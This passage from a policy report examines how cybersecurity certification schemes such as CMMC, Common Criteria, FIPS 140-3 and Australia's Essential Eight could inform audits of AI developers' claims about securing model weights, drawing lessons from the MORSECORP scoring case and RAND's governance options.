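ASD keeps individual results secret because attackers could use them to choose targets. The ANAO accepts that this risk is real but found that the existing arrangements did too little to hold entities to account. An AI developer could give the same reason for keeping its results secret. A regulator that sees the full results and checks them can provide some accountability without making them public.

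In October 2026, ASD launched the ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. Organisations will report their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. Horlyck said the new series puts more emphasis on outcomes and less on controls tied to particular technologies. RAND had taken the opposite approach in 2024 by defining security levels. ASD's experience shows that fixed levels are hard to maintain when attackers keep improving, though it doesn't prove RAND wrong.

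### What an auditor of weight security can borrow

IEC 62443 distinguishes between target, capability and achieved security levels, and this distinction applies almost unchanged to securing model weights. Google DeepMind's recommended levels are targets, and a chipmaker's statement about confidential computing describes a capability. Only an auditor's finding about a particular environment on a particular date describes an achieved level. Developers could adopt these terms now, which would make many vague claims much easier to understand.

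Auditors can also adopt the Common Criteria's practice of rating an attack by the resources it requires. RAND already describes each class of attacker by people, time, money and prior access, so an auditor can record every successful attack in those terms. If a red team of four reaches the weights in six weeks for $80,000, starting with an ordinary employee's credentials, the attack is within OC3's means and counts against an SL3 claim. If the only route found would take 60 people nine months, it doesn't contradict SL3, but the auditor should still report it, as FMV requires for vulnerabilities just above the claimed level. Auditors shouldn't add the factors into one score, as the Common Criteria does, because no amount of extra time gives a criminal gang a state's legal powers.

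The Essential Eight's main lesson for an auditor is that self-assessments need checking. An auditor can also adapt its weakest-strategy rule by scoring a developer according to the developer's lowest category.

A certificate for a whole developer would not work well, because developers change their code, staff, cloud providers and models so often that a description of the exact configuration would be out of date before the laboratory finished its evaluation. Certificates make more sense for parts that change slowly, such as encryption devices or the weight-holding modules that RAND proposed for SL5. For those modules, a starting point could be the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's guide *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which adds a factor for the number of samples an attacker needs.

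There are also too few frontier developers to support an ordinary market in testing laboratories. Smartcard laboratories test many similar products and can compare each new one with earlier ones. A laboratory for weight security might have five or six possible customers, each different, and losing one could put it out of business. Having developers pay for their own audits would therefore be a bigger problem than it is for smartcards. If all developers paid into a shared fund and a public body chose the laboratory, the laboratory would depend less on the developer it audits.

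Because there are so few developers, a government could test every one itself. ASD already offers selected organisations a long engagement in which its staff simulate a sophisticated attacker and try to stay undetected on the network. An intelligence agency has methods that no commercial laboratory can legally buy or practise, so such a test would be a much better check of an SL4 claim than a private red team. It would still not be enough for SL5, because an agency is unlikely to reveal its best techniques in a test of a private company and may not know what its foreign rivals can do.

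## Certification schemes that count controls

Many certification schemes list controls and check which ones a company has, without naming an attacker. An auditor who used RAND's benchmarks but ignored its definitions of the levels would be doing much the same. Some of these schemes also show what companies report about themselves when a contract depends on the answer.

### CMMC's three levels

The US Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. RAND's SL3 list includes CMMC's top level. A contractor's level depends mainly on the information it handles, according to the government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*.

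| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a federal contract | 15 basic ones | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an authorised outside assessor, depending on the contract | Every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most critical programmes | 24 more, from NIST SP 800-172 | A Defense Department assessment centre | Every three years |

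At every level, a senior official must also confirm each year that the company still complies.

RAND cited CMMC Level 3 before its requirements were final. The Defense Department published the final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), in the Federal Register that October, so an auditor of an SL3 claim can now test all 24 requirements. NIST had left blanks in some of them, which the Department filled in. For example, a contractor must be able to deploy an incident response team within 24 hours.

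### How the Level 2 score works

Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses points for those it doesn't meet. The size of each deduction depends on how much harm could result from not meeting the requirement.

| If the requirement is missing | Number of requirements | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could seriously exploit the network or steal data | 42 | 5 |
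| The effect on security is specific and confined | 14 | 3 |
| The effect is limited or indirect | 51 | 1 |
| Multifactor authentication or validated encryption is incomplete or absent | 2 | 3 if partly in place, 5 if absent |
| The contractor has no up-to-date system security plan | 1 | No score, because the assessor can't complete the assessment |

A contractor with a security plan and nothing else would lose 313 points and score −203.

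A contractor that scores below 110 can still get a conditional status with at least 88 points (80%). It may postpone only requirements worth one point, plus encryption that it uses but that lacks government validation. Six requirements can't be postponed at all: the security plan, controls on external connections, controls on public information, visitor escorts, physical access logs and management of physical access. The contractor then has 180 days to close the gaps. If it misses the deadline, the status expires and it can't win new contracts that require that level.

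Under these conditions, a contractor with a lower score can get conditional status when one with a higher score can't. For example, a contractor missing 22 one-point requirements scores 88 and can get it, provided none of the 22 is on the list of six, while a contractor missing a single five-point requirement scores 105 and is ineligible.

An auditor could score RAND's controls in a similar way, with points to show progress and a short list of mandatory controls. Someone would first have to choose that list. Allowing 180 days to fix gaps also suits contracts better than model weights, because a thief needs only one chance. The auditor could retest the gaps after 180 days but shouldn't award the level before then.

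Even a contractor that scores 110 can have known gaps. Assessors mark a requirement as met if the contractor has documented a permanent exception, such as one for test equipment that can't comply, or a temporary fault that it is fixing. The rule has no standard time limit for temporary faults. An auditor who uses RAND's lists should report these exceptions and faults separately instead of counting them as met.

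### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

The Defense Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase 1, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025, and Phase 2 would have made outside assessments common a year later, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. On July 13, 2026, the Department suspended Phase 2 and every later step and began a 60-day review.

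During the suspension, officials can require only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments in contracts, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, and the government still assesses some of them itself.

The Department of Defense suspended CMMC Phase 2 mainly because of cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The suspension removed the main independent check and, if the two groups are otherwise similar, perhaps a third of the cost.

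Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and called it a check at one point in time. That is a fair criticism of any count of controls, but it applies equally to self-assessments, which also depend on the contractor's honesty.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the Department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. While the suspension lasts, an auditor can test CMMC Level 3's requirements but shouldn't expect an AI developer to have a Level 3 certificate.

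### A score of 104 that should have been −142

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Defense Department in January 2021 that it had scored 104 on SP 800-171. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists both scores among the facts the company admitted, and gives the possible range as −203 to 110. The company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

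A score of 104 means that a contractor lacks between two and six requirements. Under CMMC's point values, which produce the same range of scores, a score of −142 means that it lacks at least 56 of the 110. A disagreement over a few vague words could hardly explain that gap. For three years up to January 2021, MORSECORP also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems, and CMMC's assessors can't complete an assessment without an up-to-date plan.

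The score cost MORSECORP money because of the False Claims Act. The company's contracts with the Army and Air Force required all of the controls. The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it didn't have them and that its requests for payment were therefore false claims. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The whistleblower was MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, and received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

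The delay mattered as well as the original score. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. A contractor that makes an honest mistake can therefore still face a False Claims Act case if it doesn't correct the score promptly.

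Such cases are rare. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's settlement as the ninth under an initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021. By comparison, CMMC's costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. A contractor could reasonably expect to get away with a false score, though its own staff might report it.

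An AI developer that falsely claimed SL3 would usually face less risk. The False Claims Act would apply only if the claim affected government payments, for example because a federal contract required SL3. Laws against misleading customers or investors might also apply, but someone would have to prove that a phrase like "aligned with SL3" was false. If a government agency wrote a specific edition of the SL3 list into its contracts with AI developers, a false claim would be much easier to punish, and employees would have a financial reason to report it.

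### Rating a module and testing a company

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for validating the encryption that CMMC requires. Accredited laboratories test a cryptographic module in up to 11 areas, such as authentication and physical security, and rate each from Level 1 to Level 4. The overall level is the lowest rating in any applicable area, so a module with Level 3 in ten areas and Level 2 in one is Level 2 overall. RAND's SL5 text refers to a "Level 6", which this scale doesn't include.

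The levels mostly describe features of the module. For physical security, Level 1 requires little beyond ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs. At Level 3, the module must respond to certain kinds of tampering, for instance by erasing its keys. Level 4 extends this protection to the whole enclosure and covers attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages.

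As with Common Criteria certificates, a security patch can leave a validated module unvalidated. CMMC's assessors may treat this as a temporary fault, and an auditor of weight security should too.

The UK's two Cyber Essentials certificates cover the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, user access and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. For the Plus version, an assessor also tests the company's systems, including a sample of its devices.

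CMMC also includes the type of assessment in the names of its results, such as "Level 2 (Self)" for a self-assessment. RAND's levels describe only how strong the protection should be, so a claim of "SL3" could rest on anything from a company's own opinion to a long outside audit. Developers could easily fix this by writing "SL3 (self-assessed)" or by naming the auditor and the date.

### What RAND learned from other industries

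RAND has separately studied how to get AI developers to adopt security standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines US rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information, defence contractors and cloud services. Its text refers to seven cases, but its overview lists these eight. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

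They concluded that a compliance scheme needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Companies left more gaps in their security when one of these was weak:

- **Electricity:** An industry body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it. Congress gave the body power to penalise them in 2005.
- **Payment cards:** Some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.
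- **Health records:** The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose sharply.
- **Cloud services:** Approvals took so long that some federal agencies used services without them.
- **Chemical sites:** The government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

The payment card case is the closest to an audit of model-weight security. The companies had passed a check, but the tools used in it weren't good enough to find the flaws, and customers couldn't tell that from the certificate.

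Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for AI:

| Option | Developers covered | Main checks | Security RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want federal business | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Those that volunteer | Outside audits and regular scans | Medium-low |
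| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | No common check | Low |

Mitch and colleagues' recommendation depends on how serious policymakers think the risk is. Government rules and strict standards may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, while a lighter approach may be enough if they are less worried. Government-enforced standards would be the best fit for SL4 and SL5 because they have the most potential to require defences against states.

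The ratings in the last column are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' security to say which schemes had worked best. They also expect government-enforced standards to cost the industry the most. The later suspension of CMMC's outside assessments shows how cost can halt a scheme that is already law.

### What these schemes have that RAND's levels lack

CMMC's rules cover several things that RAND has left open:

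| Feature | CMMC | RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | The Defense Department sets the text and can rule that a compensating control is equally effective | RAND publishes new lists, but nobody has to use the latest one or can settle what counts as equivalent |
| Accredited assessors | A single body authorises outside assessment companies, and the government checks their own security | Anyone can offer to audit a claim |
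| Independence | Assessors can't assess a company that they helped prepare for CMMC in the past three years | The developer and auditor set their own rules |
| Appeals | A contractor can appeal to the outside assessor and then to the accreditation body, or within 21 days against a government assessment | Nobody has the authority to decide a dispute |
| Penalties | Loss of eligibility for contracts, and possible liability under the False Claims Act | None |

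A certification scheme with an owner can still use an outdated text. CMMC, for example, still uses the 2020 edition of SP 800-171, although NIST has published a newer one. But every contractor at least knows which edition applies, whereas two developers that claim SL3 could be using different RAND lists.

A developer and its auditor can put some of these missing rules into their contract. They can name the edition, choose an independent expert to settle disputes over compensating controls or words such as "elite", and bar auditors who recently advised the developer. The developer can also promise to correct its public claim within, say, 30 days of a worse result. MORSECORP took 11 months to make such a correction.

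A private contract can't accredit auditors for the whole industry or trigger the public penalties of the False Claims Act. A government or an industry body would have to adopt the levels for that, and it would need a more precise text than the 2024 lists. RAND's 2026 framework for SL3 would be a better starting point, but SL4 has no equivalent yet.
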